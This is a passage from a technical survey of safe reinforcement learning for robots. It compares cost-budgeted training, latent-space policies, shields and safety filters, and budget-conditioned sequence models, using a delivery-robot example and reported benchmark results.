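where $Q_c$ is the predicted cost after the action, $V_c$ is a reference cost for the state, and λ is a fixed setting. With λ = 2, one of the delivery robot's slow trips counts about 55 times as much as a fast one. If the log contains equally many of each, a perfectly trained decoder produces the fast route 1.8% of the time. Lucky trips don't mislead it, because the weight depends on the route's predicted cost and not on the result of the individual trip.

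LSPC then freezes the decoder and trains another network to choose, for each state, the $z$ with the highest predicted reward. This network can only choose values between −ε and ε, near the center of the normal distribution. The decoder's training objective makes costly actions rare in the latent space, but it doesn't force them outside this range. If any value in the range decodes to the fast route, a network that maximizes reward will find it, and the robot will always drive fast. Otherwise, the robot will always drive slowly.

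Koirala and colleagues bound how far the cost can exceed the budget, assuming the learned, safe and optimal policies are similar. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the two divergences between these policies would have to be around 0.00001 for the bound to fall below the largest possible cost.

In the LSPC paper's own tests, the method's average cost was between 0.20 and 0.29 times the budget on the three standard groups of tasks. Two later papers report higher costs for LSPC. *Beyond Hard Constraints* reports averages of 1.10, 1.01 and 1.24 times the budget, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.29, 0.32 and 1.22. The second paper used stricter budgets of 5 or 10, which probably explains part of the difference. LSPC's training doesn't use the budget, so a policy that is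 safe under a loose budget can easily exceed a tight one.

Keswani and colleagues' own method, FOCAL, also uses a conditional variational autoencoder, but it replaces the cost estimate with a *hazard critic*, which estimates the worst violation still to come if the robot acts as safely as possible after the current action. A state scores 25 if it contains a violation and −1 otherwise, and FOCAL treats an action as feasible if its predicted hazard is zero or less.

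Training pulls the decoder's output toward the recorded action. It also pulls the output toward higher reward when the critic rates the state and action as feasible, and toward lower hazard when it rates them as infeasible. FOCAL follows the critic's slope directly because exponential weights like LSPC's magnify errors. With λ = 2, underestimating an action's cost by 1 multiplies its weight by 7.4.

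At run time, FOCAL draws 16 latent vectors, decodes them into actions, and discards those that the hazard critic rates as infeasible. It executes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward, or the least hazardous action if none remains. It spreads the vectors widely when the state seems far from danger and narrowly when it seems close.

FOCAL kept the average cost within budget on all 26 tasks tested. FISOR, an earlier method that also uses a hazard critic, did the same but had lower average returns on two of the three groups of tasks. FOCAL's critic was unreliable, and on three tasks it rated between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps before a violation as feasible. Bad actions later in the episode may explain some of these errors.

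The scoring also allows some risk. In a random environment, the critic learns an average over outcomes, so an action that causes a violation with probability $p$ scores about $25p-(1-p)$. This is negative when $p$ is below 1/26 (about 3.8%), so FOCAL would allow the fast route even if it caused a collision in 3% of trips.

Keswani and colleagues also varied the spread of the latent vectors in a trained policy, which is close to an intervention. The spread affected safety, but a narrower spread wasn't always safer, so the center of a latent space isn't necessarily its safest region. On a drone task, reducing a fixed spread from 1 to 0.1 raised the cost from 0.80 to 1.33 times the budget, while the adaptive spread gave 0.58.

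### Which actions fit the remaining budget

FOCAL's hazard critic estimates whether a violation can be avoided. A CMDP allows some cost, so *Beyond Hard Constraints* extends the idea to cost budgets. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the lowest expected cost achievable after first taking action $a$. With a remaining budget $\delta$, a state is safe if $V(s)\le\delta$ and an action is safe if $Q(s,a)\le\delta$. The sets of safe states and actions don't depend on the reward, so the method can learn them before it trains the policy.

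If a robot updates its budget by subtracting only the costs that actually occur, its expected total cost can exceed the original budget. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 3 for a day of eight deliveries. The fast route has an expected cost of 2, so it is allowed. A trip without a collision leaves the budget at 3, so the fast route stays allowed. A robot that takes the fast route whenever it is allowed will continue until its first collision, which has a cost of 4. Its expected cost for the day is 3.98, well over the budget.

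The paper's remedy, leaving out discounting, is the update

$$\delta' = V(s')+\delta-Q(s,a).$$

The robot's budget now falls by the expected cost of each trip, whether or not it collides. After one fast trip the budget is 3 − 2 = 1, which isn't enough for another. The day's expected cost is 2 and its return is 52. The update doesn't use the actual cost, so the robot doesn't have to detect its own collisions, as it would with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT).

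The paper proves that every policy that takes only safe actions under this rule keeps its expected cost within the budget. The rule also excludes some good policies. For a budget of 3, the best return is 54, which requires choosing the route at random, but the rule doesn't allow the fast route when less than 2 of the budget remains. With a budget of 0.5 for a single delivery, the robot always drives slowly and earns 6 instead of 7.

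For offline learning, the method first trains cost critics to estimate $V$ and $Q$. It then pairs each recorded action with random budgets large enough to allow it, and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the resulting data. Every recorded step remains usable, and one policy works for all budgets. But the theorem doesn't cover this policy, because the critics are approximate and the policy only imitates and improves on safe examples, with no run-time check that its actions are safe.

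In the three groups of standard tasks, the average cost was 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81 times the budget. On two button-pressing tasks, the returns were only 7 and 12 on a scale where 100 is the best return in the data. In a test based on ship movements in the Singapore Strait, the policy completed 88% of voyages, compared with 73% for the next-best method. The policy came too close to other ships at a rate of 0.26, lower than the recorded ships' 0.30 but higher than the other methods' rates.

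### Filters that read a learned representation

A safety filter can also use a learned representation instead of a physical model. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced *latent shielding*. The agent learns a world model that predicts future latent states, and a classifier marks each predicted state as safe or unsafe. Before acting, the agent simulates several futures that begin with the proposed action. If too many contain a violation, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none passes, it picks an action at random.

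An untrained shield can block the exploration that would correct it. For example, if the classifier marks everything as unsafe, the agent can't collect the experience needed to correct the classifier. For this reason, He and colleagues switch the shield on only after the classifier's error has stopped falling quickly, which leaves the agent unprotected at the start.

Later filters apply Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the idea behind ShieldVLA's safety critic, to the latent state. If $h(z)$ is the current safety margin, negative in a failure, the critic learns the smallest margin still to come, which satisfies

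$$V(z)=\min\Big\{h(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent state after action $a$. Most such filters enforce a single definition of failure, so a new safety rule means training a new filter.

Tabbara and colleagues tried to avoid this by making the written constraint part of the latent state. The π0.5 model processes the camera images, the constraint and the robot's joint positions together, and its output tokens are averaged into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which the safety critic uses to score each proposed action. During training, the margin came from exact distances in the simulator, because vision-language models weren't reliable enough to provide it. The best of the eleven they tested, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized only 56% of failures.

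In two of the tasks, a robot arm had to move a block or wipe up dirt while avoiding one or two named objects. For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed.

| Filter | Moving a block: success | Moving a block: collisions | Wiping: success | Wiping: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 62% | 84% |
| Uses exact simulator state | 60% | 46% | 9% | 48% |
| Uses images and text | 40% | 46% | 6% | 72% |

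The filter reduced collisions but also prevented much of the work. When the filter used images and text, the wiping robot removed almost no dirt and still collided in 72% of episodes. The filter did better at a stacking task, where the constraint specified the next block to grasp. Without the filter, the controller always went for a wrong block. With the filter using images and text, the arm grasped only correct blocks in 80% of episodes with three blocks and completed the stack in 52%.

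Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the filter responds to the text by placing two objects in a scene and naming only one as an obstacle. In block-moving runs, the arm hit the named object 26% of the time when the controller drove toward it, and touched the other object 74% of the time when the controller drove toward that one. This difference is good behavioral evidence that the filter's actions depend on the constraint. With objects that the filter hadn't been trained on, the rates were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

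### Finding the target in a model's attention

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, use a model's internal state for a narrower purpose, to identify the object a robot arm is supposed to pick up. A collision filter has to exclude that object from its list of obstacles because the arm must touch it. They found this information in an *attention head*, a part of a transformer that determines how strongly each token draws on others. One head in π0.5 consistently focuses on the object that the arm is about to approach.

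Their filter, KNOWS, requires no training of the policy:

1. A segmentation model finds the movable objects, and the program fits an ellipsoid around each one. It updates their positions at every step.
2. The program adds up the head's attention on each object over recent steps and divides by the object's visible area, so that large objects have no advantage.
3. If one object leads clearly, it is the target. Otherwise, every object counts as an obstacle.
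4. A barrier-function filter keeps the gripper away from the obstacles. If no command can do so, the arm stops.

The tests used the SafeLIBERO tasks plus a level in which the obstacle moves. The comparison filter received the obstacle's exact position only at the start of each episode. These figures are averages over four groups of tasks.

| Obstacles | Measure | No filter | Fixed obstacle | KNOWS |
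|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | Collisions | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| | Completed without collision | 12% | 63% | 60% |
| In the arm's path | Collisions | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| | Completed without collision | 20% | 56% | 54% |
| Moving | Collisions | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| | Completed without collision | 21% | 26% | 56% |

The paper's main reported improvement, 43%, refers to a drop of about 44 percentage points in collisions with moving obstacles. Much of that drop probably comes from tracking the obstacles, since the other filter kept avoiding an obstacle's old position after it had moved. Testing a filter that tracked obstacles but took the target from the written instruction would show how much the attention head adds. The system took 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available.

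Park and colleagues also recorded the head's attention in 80 episodes without using it for control. Early attention on the target distinguished successful from failed episodes with an AUC of 0.89, so a randomly chosen successful episode scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. Attention on the object's destination had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance.

This supports the claim that the head carries information about the target, but it isn't evidence that the head represents danger, and π0.5 collided in most episodes without the filter. Park and colleagues did not alter the head's attention to see whether the arm would go elsewhere, so whether the policy itself uses this signal remains untested.

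### When safety depends on a learned encoder

Proofs for filters on known dynamics refer to positions, speeds and braking distances, which engineers can measure, whereas a latent filter's safe set consists of vectors produced by an encoder. If the encoder gives the same vector for a clear table and for one with a glass on it, the critic will score both scenes the same, however well it is trained. Safety margins are also harder to choose. Engineers can allow for a distance sensor that is off by 5 centimeters, but they don't know what a margin on a critic's score corresponds to in physical units.

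He and colleagues acknowledge that latent shielding gives up the formal guarantees of ordinary shields, and Tabbara and colleagues make no guarantee either. When Tabbara and colleagues trained a separate filter for each object in the wiping task, the collision rate was 18% with the exact simulator state and 58% with images. The learned critic causes errors as well as the encoder. In the block-moving task, the shared filter had a collision rate of 46% even with the exact state, the same as with images.

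KNOWS keeps more of the physical model. It represents obstacles by their positions and sizes in meters, and uses learned networks only to locate the objects and identify the target. Park and colleagues describe its barrier condition as a practical margin rather than a proof. The condition protects only the gripper, so the elbow can hit something. If the attention head focuses on the wrong object, the filter removes a real obstacle from its list and lets the arm run into it.

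## Changing the budget, the task or the environment after training

Engineers train a policy or compute a shield for particular conditions, which can change after deployment. A warehouse manager may lower a robot's safety budget, give it a different job (changing the task reward), let more people onto the floor (changing the dynamics), or add to the list of things it must not touch (changing the definition of the hazard). Each change invalidates a different part of the earlier work.

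The delivery robot trained for a budget of 0.5 takes the fast route 25% of the time. If the manager lowers the budget to 0.25, the robot still incurs a cost of 0.5, twice what is now allowed. If instead the fast route gets busier and its collision probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the same behavior incurs a cost of 0.75. A shield that enforces a 5% bound on collisions also fails when the route gets busier, because it still lets the robot take the fast route 10% of the time, which now causes a collision in 7.5% of deliveries. But the shield stays valid when only the reward changes. If the slow route's reward rises from 6 to 12, the fast route is as dangerous as before, so only the policy has to change.

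| What changes | Policy trained for one budget | Shield or safety filter | Sequence model with a budget token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Retrain | Set a new bound, if the filter allows some risk | Enter the new budget, within the range of the data |
| Task reward | Retrain on the new reward and the old cost | Keep the filter and train a new task policy | Recalculate the recorded returns and retrain |
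| Dynamics | Gather new experience and retrain | Correct the model and recompute the safe set | Record new episodes and retrain, unless the model can adapt from its history |
| Hazard | Define a new cost and retrain | Write a new specification and recompute the safe set from the same model | Recalculate the recorded costs and retrain |

A filter can serve many tasks because its safe set does not depend on the reward. It also keeps working after engineers retrain the policy, although Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, warn that the filter can hide that the policy no longer behaves safely on its own.

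Recalculating returns or costs for a sequence model takes little computation, but it helps only if the agent happened to do the new task well or avoid the new hazard in some recorded episodes. The data also limit how far a new budget can change the model's behavior. CDT's cost followed the budget in Liu and colleagues' original tests, but *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports that CDT exceeded the budget on eight tasks, in which robots had to reach a goal or press buttons, whatever cost the operator requested. On one of them, where the budget was 25, the cost went only from 40.9 to 37.8 over the whole range of requests. A request can't produce behavior that is missing from the recordings, which is why Bai and colleagues' coverage theorem requires recorded episodes that match the request.

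Some filters also take the hazard as an input. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a latent safety filter that receives, at run time, an image of the situation to avoid, much as Tabbara and colleagues' filter receives a sentence. The filter trains on many constraints so that it can interpolate between them. Tabbara and colleagues' results with unfamiliar objects show that such a filter can quickly lose its effect outside the range it was trained on.

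### New budgets without a sequence model

An ordinary policy may also be able to adapt to a new budget, which researchers often present as a special strength of sequence models. Sauté RL already includes the remaining budget in the policy's input, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method includes the multiplier. Two later methods test this idea more directly.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy online for a whole range of budgets. Their method, CCPO, first collects experience with policies for a few budgets. It then learns critics that separate the situation from the budget:

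$$Q(s,a\mid\kappa)=\psi(s,a)^{\top}z(\kappa).$$

The vector ψ describes the state and action, and $z$ describes the budget, so the critics can estimate returns and costs for budgets that no policy has used. For each budget, CCPO then calculates an improved set of action probabilities,

$$q_\kappa(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s,\kappa)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a\mid\kappa)-\lambda_\kappa\,Q_c(s,a\mid\kappa)}{\tau_\kappa}\Big),$$

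and trains a single network to imitate them. A small convex optimization problem determines the multiplier $\lambda_\kappa$ and the temperature $\tau_\kappa$, which controls how far the probabilities move in one update.

Yao and colleagues collected data with budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested 13 budgets from 10 to 70. They compared CCPO with a Lagrangian learner that received the budget as an extra input, and with blends of actions from two policies trained for neighboring budgets. The table shows how far the cost exceeded the budget on average, with any cost within the budget counted as zero excess.

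| Task | CCPO | SAC-Lagrangian with budget input | Blended PPO-Lagrangian policies | Blended TRPO-Lagrangian policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.6 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Car, circle | 1.6 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| Drone, circle | 0.3 | 13.2 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| Drone, run | 0.2 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 48.0 |
| Ant, run | 3.1 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

The learner therefore needed both the budget as an input and a way to estimate what would happen under budgets it hadn't tried. CCPO exceeded its budgets by the least on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, the ant, the blended TRPO policies were safer but earned about 5% less reward. When Yao and colleagues trained the TRPO blend on six budgets instead of three, CCPO still exceeded its budgets by far less, but that comparison leaves out the ant.

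CCPO learns by acting in the environment. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt to new budgets using recorded data alone. Their method, CAPS, trains two policies with a standard offline algorithm, one to maximize reward and one to minimize cost, and keeps the critics from that training. At each step:

1. Both policies propose an action.
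2. The cost critic predicts how much more cost each action would lead to if the cost-minimizing policy took over afterwards.
3. The program discards any action for which this prediction, added to the cost so far, exceeds the budget.
4. It executes the remaining action with the highest predicted return. If none remains, it executes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

CAPS kept the average cost within the budget in 34 of the 38 standard tasks, each tested with three budgets. CDT and constraints-penalized Q-learning, which trained a separate policy for every budget, each did so in about half. Nine of the Q-learning method's successes were driving tasks in which its scaled return was slightly negative. Retraining for a known budget therefore does not guarantee that a policy will meet it. When Chemingui and colleagues tightened the budgets to 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, CAPS met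 them in only 18 tasks and CDT in 11.

In exchange, CAPS had lower returns. Its average in Safety-Gymnasium was 36, compared with 54 for CDT on the same scale, and on the four button-pressing tasks it stayed within the budget with returns between −8 and 14. Its guarantee is also weak in random environments. The theorem allows the cost to exceed the budget by ε for every remaining step, where ε is the largest difference that chance can make to the lowest achievable future cost. For a day of eight deliveries with a budget of 3, ε is 4, so the bound is 3 + 8 × 4 = 35, which is more than the 32 the robot would incur by colliding every time. The robot's actual expected cost would be 3.98, as in the earlier example where the budget falls only when a collision occurs.

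### Learning a new environment from its history

A long input is more useful when the environment is unfamiliar. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a policy with fixed weights receives the actions, rewards and costs from its earlier episodes in the current environment. If it collided in one corner during the first episode, it can avoid that corner in the second. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) adds a cost budget to this setting with a method called SCARED.

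The policy should maximize its total reward over $K$ episodes in a new environment while keeping the expected cost of *each* episode within the budget. If the limit applied only to the average over all episodes, the agent could exceed the budget in early episodes and compensate with lower costs in later ones. The standard Lagrangian method would use one multiplier per episode. Engineers would then have to fix the number of episodes before training, and the multipliers for later episodes would get fewer updates, which makes training unstable.

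SCARED uses a single multiplier and a *hinge penalty*, which is zero for any episode within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k\Big]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ J_k-\kappa\big).$$

Here $G_k$ is the return of episode $k$ and $J_k$ is its expected cost. Suppose that the budget is 0.5 and two episodes have expected costs of 0.9 and 0.1. Without the hinge, the excess of 0.4 and the saving of 0.4 would cancel out, and the policy would receive no penalty. With the hinge, the penalty is 0.4λ. After each policy update, the multiplier changes in proportion to the worst episode's difference from the budget:

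$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,\max_k(J_k-\kappa)\big).$$

The hinge also stops the cycling that occurred with the delivery robot under the ordinary Lagrangian method. For a single delivery, the objective is now $6+4p-\lambda\max(0,\,2p-0.5)$. For any λ above 2, this rises until $p$ reaches 25% and then falls, so the best response is the optimal mixture. Starting from λ = 1.90 with η = 0.5, the robot would drive fast once and λ would rise to 2.65. After that, $p$ would stay at 25% and λ at 2.65.

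Moeini and colleagues prove the general version, which is that if the problem has no duality gap and an optimal policy exists, every fixed point of the two updates is an optimal policy within the budget. They don't prove that training reaches such a point. In practice, critics estimate return and cost, and the policy receives a penalty on predicted cost only in episodes that exceed the budget.

SCARED is a form of constrained training. It learns by trial and error in many simulated environments under a CMDP constraint, with many violations during training, and stops updating its weights only afterward. The policy receives the remaining cost budget as an input but no return target, so an operator can't request an impossible combination of the two.

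### The test with obstacles at the edge

Many earlier tests of in-context learning placed the goal at random on a map and held out some positions for testing, so an agent could succeed by interpolating between positions it already knew. Moeini and colleagues made the test harder by systematically changing the layout between training and testing. In a 9 × 9 grid with, for example, 25 obstacles, the agent starts at the center and perceives only its own position. During training, a cell at distance $d$ from the center contains an obstacle with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$, so most obstacles are near the center. During testing, the probability is proportional to $e^{\alpha d}$, so most are near the edge. The goal's location also shifts outward in this way between training and testing.

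They used the same design for a simulated point robot and a simulated car without distance sensors. Two other tasks, in which a half-cheetah or an ant had to run at a target speed, were easier because the test speeds came from the training range.

The experiments compared SCARED with two kinds of alternatives. *Safe algorithm distillation* trains a transformer to imitate the recorded learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian, in the hope that it will reproduce the learning process as well as the actions. *Safe meta-learning* trains a policy that can adapt quickly to a new environment by updating its weights there.

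SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments. Safe distillation did nearly as well in the grid but learned more slowly. For the point robot and the car, its return improved but its cost didn't fall, and for the ant, its cost rose while its return dropped. Of the two meta-learning methods, a penalized version of MAML failed to combine safety with a high return in any environment. The other, SafeMeta, had a higher return than MAML in the running tasks but didn't reduce its violations. When the researchers varied the budget, only SCARED responded consistently. Its return rose with the budget, and nearly all its episodes stayed within budget.

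These results favor learning from history over imitating a learner or updating weights, but the comparison isn't entirely even. Safe distillation depends heavily on how many learning histories it has, while SCARED could train in the simulator. The meta-learning methods, by design, didn't receive the earlier episodes as input, although those episodes are the main source of information in these tasks.

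In the grid, the agent finds out where an obstacle is by stepping on it, so adapting uses some of its budget, and no policy could guarantee zero collisions. A robot that can't detect its own collisions would learn nothing from them.

### Checking SCARED's actions against the budget

SCARED receives the budget as an input, but nothing stops it from choosing an action that will probably exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a check on each action. Several cost critics, trained together with the policy, predict the future cost of each candidate from a learned representation of the state and the history. The shield uses the highest of these predictions, $\hat Q_c$, and multiplies the action's weight by

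$$e^{-\max(0,\ \hat Q_c-b)},$$

where $b$ is the remaining budget. For continuous actions, it draws eight candidates from the policy and applies the same factor to each.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.5 and the critics correctly predict a cost of 2 for the fast route. The factor is $e^{-1.5}\approx 0.22$. A policy that would have chosen the fast route half of the time now chooses it 18% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.36. But a policy that would have chosen it 90% of the time still does so 67% of the time, at an expected cost of 1.3. The shield makes high-cost actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, so whether the robot stays within its budget still depends on the policy. Kwon and colleagues also tried a hard version that removes such actions. It reduced cost only slightly and not in every environment, so they kept the soft one.

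In three of SCARED's five environments, the difference was visible from the first episodes:

| Environment | Return: SCARED | Return: with shield | Cost: SCARED | Cost: with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Half-cheetah | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

The half-cheetah became too cautious, probably because the learned model made its largest prediction errors for that robot. The shielded policy at first incurred more cost than SCARED for the point robot and the car. It incurred less only from the third episode on for the point robot and from the second for the car. The average reductions of 25% and 20% that Kwon and colleagues report for these robots leave out the earlier episodes, which matter most to anyone who needs safety from the first trial.

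Across different budgets, the shielded policy earned 10% to 54% more reward than SCARED in every environment except half-cheetah. In the grid, with a budget near 1, the shielded policy's total return passed 40 while SCARED's stayed below 10, so SCARED had left much of its budget unused. The shielded policy exceeded the budget mainly when the budget was close to zero. Training the shield also changes the representation that the policy uses, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the run-time check.

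Kwon and colleagues prove that the safety margin after an action is at least the predicted margin before it, minus the errors of the critic and the learned model. The bound applies to one step at a time, and they state that it doesn't certify the safety of the running system.

### Adapting a trained decision transformer

The Q-Barrier needs critics that train with the policy. Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, published at the AISTATS conference, instead look for a better input to a transformer that can also predict future states. Before an episode begins, their method, SAS, works as follows:

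1. The model imagines several episodes from the starting state.
2. The program rates how familiar each imagined step is, meaning how likely the model considers that state and action.
3. It picks the episode whose least familiar step is the most familiar, and cuts out the few steps leading up to that point.
4. With this fragment as a prompt, the model imagines more episodes. The program picks the one that most consistently avoids heading toward less familiar situations, and cuts out a new fragment.
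5. The robot acts with the new fragment at the start of its input.

The name refers to a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that never rises along a well-behaved trajectory. Here it measures the drop in familiarity from the current step to the least familiar step ahead.

On 12 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SAS reduced CDT's average cost from 1.18 to 0.895 times the budget without lowering its return. CDT met the budget on three tasks alone and on nine with SAS, although four of those nine were within 6% of the limit. On one navigation task, SAS raised the cost from 1.12 to 1.27 times the budget.

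SAS does not use cost. It works when most of the recorded behavior is safe, which Han and colleagues say is true of the standard data. If 90% of the delivery robot's recorded trips had used the fast route, SAS would rate that route as the most familiar and steer the robot toward it. The imagined episodes also come from the old data, so they contain no information about how a new environment differs. The tests show safer behavior in the tasks the data came from, which is different from what SCARED achieved.

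*Safe-CDT*, listed at ICML 2026, is designed for environments with different dynamics. It adjusts the return and cost targets that CDT takes as input, according to how often the robot has achieved them, and also fine-tunes a small set of added weights. On its main pair of environments, it had the lowest violation rate of the methods compared, and its average cost was 8.56 with a budget of 30. An average that far below the budget is safe, but the robot may have given up return it could have achieved. Results on other pairs were mixed.

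### Updating a shield while the policy learns

When the dynamics differ from the model, a shield has to be recomputed from new data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) does this during training. The agent starts with a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. It estimates these from its own experience, and the program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are almost as safe.

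In one test, which resembles the delivery robot's choice, the agent picks one of two roads at a crossroads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but carries a risk at every step. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the risky road, earned a reward of 9.57 and had a violation in 40.1% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it earned 5.12 and had no violations. With its lookahead shortened to 75 steps, the shield had no effect, and the agent again had violations in 40.1% of episodes.

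In a harder task, where an agent had to collect rewards near a gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced violations from 99.2% of episodes to about 4%. It also lowered the return to 8.3, compared with 19.9 for a shield given the true probabilities. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were still unsafe. The shield had kept the agent on a familiar route because it overestimated the risk of less explored ones.

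To reduce this problem, 5% of the agent's actions during training are random and bypass the shield, so learning is not fully protected. In some tasks, the return also dropped temporarily after an update because the policy had to adapt to the new shield.

The method assumes that the true probabilities stay the same. Suppose the delivery robot has made 800 fast trips with 400 collisions, and the collision probability then rises to 3/4. After 100 more trips with 75 collisions, the pooled estimate is only 53%. To keep collisions to 5% of deliveries, a shield using this estimate would allow fast trips in 9.5% of deliveries, but the robot would collide in 7.1%. To keep up with such a change, engineers have to notice it and discard the old data.

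### Keeping old safety while learning a new task

Retraining a policy without a shield carries the opposite risk, because the policy may learn the new task but forget how to be safe in the old one. Anisimov and colleagues' method, SafeAdapt, prevents this by limiting how far the weights can move. Engineers first mark every action that could lead directly to a failure in the old task. The program then calculates a range for each weight. Any network whose weights are all within these ranges still ranks a safe action highest in every state where a dangerous one exists. After each training update on the new task, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value.

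To certify a range, the program checks the total probability the network gives to safe actions. If a state has three safe actions and one dangerous one, this total must be above 3/4. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4, while the dangerous one's is below 1/4, so an agent that always takes the most probable action will take a safe one.

The researchers trained a policy on a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, then retrained it on a different arrangement of holes. With all three retraining methods, the policy reached the goal every time in the new arrangement. In the original arrangement, only 10% of episodes were safe after ordinary retraining, compared with 60% after a standard method that penalizes changes to important weights and 100% after SafeAdapt.

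The certificate covers only the old arrangement of holes, so it helps a robot that will return to its earlier workplace but doesn't guarantee safety in the new one. It also requires a list of every state where some action is dangerous. Anisimov and colleagues tested grids of up to 8 × 8 cells, and at that size SafeAdapt's performance on the new task was already falling slightly behind.

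## What each design costs in data, computation and delay

How often engineers can practically retrain a policy or recompute a shield depends on how much data or how many unsafe trials learning requires, how much computation is needed before deployment, how long each action is delayed, and how much knowledge engineers have to supply. Reducing one of these often increases another.

| Cost | Constrained training | Shield or safety filter | Sequence model with budget tokens |
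|---|---|---|---|
| Data or unsafe trials | Often millions of steps, with violations | None for a known model, otherwise enough samples to estimate it | Recorded episodes, including safe ones with high returns |
| Computation before deployment | Training the policy | Computing the safe set and training the policy | Training on the recordings |
| Delay per action | The policy network alone | The policy network plus a lookup, an optimization or a simulation | A network that processes a stretch of history |
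| Engineering knowledge | A cost signal | A model, a specification and a way to identify the current state | A cost for every recorded step, and cost measurements during operation |

Unsafe trials can be the most serious burden. To estimate the fast route's collision probability of 1/2 to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, the delivery robot needs about 400 fast trips, and about 200 of them end in a collision. A shield that starts from a known probability needs none of these trips. A sequence model can learn from old logs, but the collisions in those logs have already happened to other robots. Collisions in a simulator use only computing time, which made SafeVLA's millions of training steps practical. Running a filter during training avoids most violations and sometimes speeds up learning, but someone has to build the filter before training starts.

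### How the work of building a shield grows

The standard algorithm for computing a shield examines every state of the model, and each new feature multiplies the number of states. On a warehouse floor divided into 20 × 20 squares, a robot has 400 possible positions. With one person on the floor, there are 400² = 160,000 combinations of positions, and with three people there are 25.6 billion. This growth is the main reason to leave everything irrelevant to safety out of the model.

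*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that connects shield synthesis to standard reinforcement learning software. Before training, it calculates the risk of every action in every state and stores the results. At run time, the shield only looks up the risk and compares it with a threshold, so it adds very little delay. Engineers can change the threshold without repeating the calculation.

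To use TempestPy, engineers have to write a model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, along with a formal safety property and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. A companion library writes the PRISM model automatically for a set of grid worlds, but Pranger and Könighofer describe modeling as the main remaining obstacle for other environments. TempestPy also represents every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces.

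A continuous system has infinitely many states, so shield synthesis usually divides the state space into a grid of cells. A cell counts as safe only if some action takes every state in it to safe cells. Large cells mix safe states with dangerous ones, so the shield rejects some safe states too. Each wrongly rejected cell makes the cells that lead to it look dangerous, and the shield may end up rejecting the whole grid. Smaller cells reduce this problem, but there are more of them, so synthesis takes much longer.

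In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) changed the coordinates so that they could use larger cells. For a satellite that circles around obstacles, they replaced the usual two position coordinates with an angle and a distance from the center. For a ball that the controller must keep bouncing, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free fall.

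| System | Cells: original | Cells: new coordinates | Time: original | Time: new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

Policies trained with the new shields did at least as well as those trained with the original ones. But finding the right coordinates takes insight. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy and height, instead of its energy and velocity, the shield rejected every cell, because a ball with a given energy and height could be either rising or falling. The times in the table come from a method that tests sample points in each cell. An earlier analysis of the ball with guaranteed results took 41 hours instead of 19 minutes.

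### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

To compute a safe set with guarantees for continuous dynamics, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also uses a grid. With M points in each of n dimensions, the grid has $M^n$ points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the totals for M = 101, which are 10,201 points in two dimensions, more than 100 million in four and more than a trillion in six. Storing the six-dimensional grid takes several terabytes. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 dimensions, since each joint has a position and a velocity, and its grid would need about $10^{28}$ points.

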